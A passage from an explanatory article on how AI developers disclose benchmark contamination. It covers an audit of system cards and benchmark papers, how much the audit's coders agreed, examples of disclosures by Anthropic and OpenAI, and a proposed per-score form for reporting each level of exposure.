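| Distributional | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired (21 documents where it could occur) | 5% | 38% |

No document addressed all five types. The 5% for direct contamination is two benchmark papers. None of the 12 system cards had information about direct contamination for the score in question.

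The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the five types and three other reporting details. When one coder graded five documents a second time, agreement with the first attempt was 0.84.

Kappa can understate agreement when nearly every grade is the same. Almost all the grades for derivative contamination were "absent", so kappa was 0.00 even though the coders gave the same grade in 79% of the documents. The problem was more serious for acquired contamination, because the coders often disagreed about whether the category applied. One of the researchers settled the disputed grades, so the percentages in the table depend partly on that person's judgment.

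The audit also counts only checks on the first score, so a laboratory that carefully examined ten other benchmarks would still count as having disclosed nothing. The percentages therefore describe how people report a typical score and may understate what a laboratory discloses in the rest of a system card.

### What laboratories disclose

The decontamination section in Anthropic's system cards shrank from about four pages for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to less than one page for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

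For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic checked three benchmarks for contamination. According to *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the model's card, the company left out MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination. Other notes from the same site describe how the training data was filtered, including a search for near-identical images.

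The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on decontamination. The company mentions removing duplicates and filtering the training data in general, and it comments on contamination in some entries for individual benchmarks. It notes that the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming test, were written from scratch, which makes exposure at the label and data levels unlikely until someone publishes them. For ArXivMath, it warns about source documents, which belong to the semantic level. Neither remark covers similar problems or facts about the benchmarks. For SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects, Anthropic reports a score of 81.2% and does not discuss contamination.

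Other public descriptions of training data are too general to show whether a particular test was included. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, reference works and source code, that the company "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Some developers of open models disclose much more, including the search procedures for K2-Horizon and Nemotron 3.5.

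### Reporting exposure level by level

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every published score. For each type of contamination, the person reporting the score enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Anyone who enters "unknown" should explain whether nobody could verify the answer, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. Other fields cover results for subgroups of items, the testing conditions, and whether others can generate new items.

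The same form would work with the survey's levels if it split the semantic level into its main parts. The table shows how a developer might fill in the form for an invented benchmark that includes the baker's problem.

| Kind of exposure | Entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Label level | Controlled | We searched all training data for shared 8-grams and removed the matches. |
| Data level | Controlled | The same search covered questions without answers. |
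| Semantic level, reworded items | Unknown | Not checked. |
| Semantic level, source documents | Not controlled | The textbook was in the training data. |
| Semantic level, similar problems | Not controlled | Accuracy was 3 points lower when we changed the numbers. |
| Information level | Unknown | We did not search for descriptions of the benchmark. |

Someone testing a closed model from outside would have to enter "unknown" in more rows, but could still measure the effect of changing the numbers in the test questions. The "unknown" entries would show which information only the developer can supply.

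Attaching the form to a score has an advantage over describing the benchmark once, because a benchmark that is clean at its release can leak later, and one model may have seen it while another has not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly points out that detection methods can find past contamination but cannot guarantee that a benchmark will stay clean. The Contamination Transparency Card, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed in 2026, documents a benchmark when it is released and divides overlap into exact, syntactic, semantic and task-level forms. Angulo and colleagues class the first three as direct contamination and the last as distributional.

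Outsiders cannot verify the form's entries. A company could write "controlled" after a superficial search, and its score would look more trustworthy than that of a competitor who honestly wrote "unknown". Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that the form can only make a missing claim conspicuous, and that filling it in could become a formality. They provide a program that flags weak entries, such as "unknown" in every row. Requiring a description of the search, as in the table, would help more, because readers who see that it was an 8-gram search know that it misses paraphrases.

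The form would also add many pages to a system card that reports dozens of benchmarks, because each benchmark needs six explained entries. A developer could shorten the form by describing the general filtering once and listing only the exceptions.

The coders agreed poorly, which raises a further doubt about whether people would understand the categories in the same way. Developers should find it easier to complete the form than the coders found it to grade the documents, because developers know what they did and the coders had to infer it from someone else's text. But developers would still have to decide what counts as a similar problem or a thorough enough search. Angulo and colleagues have since written stricter rules for some of these decisions, but have not yet tested them or studied how well developers complete the form.
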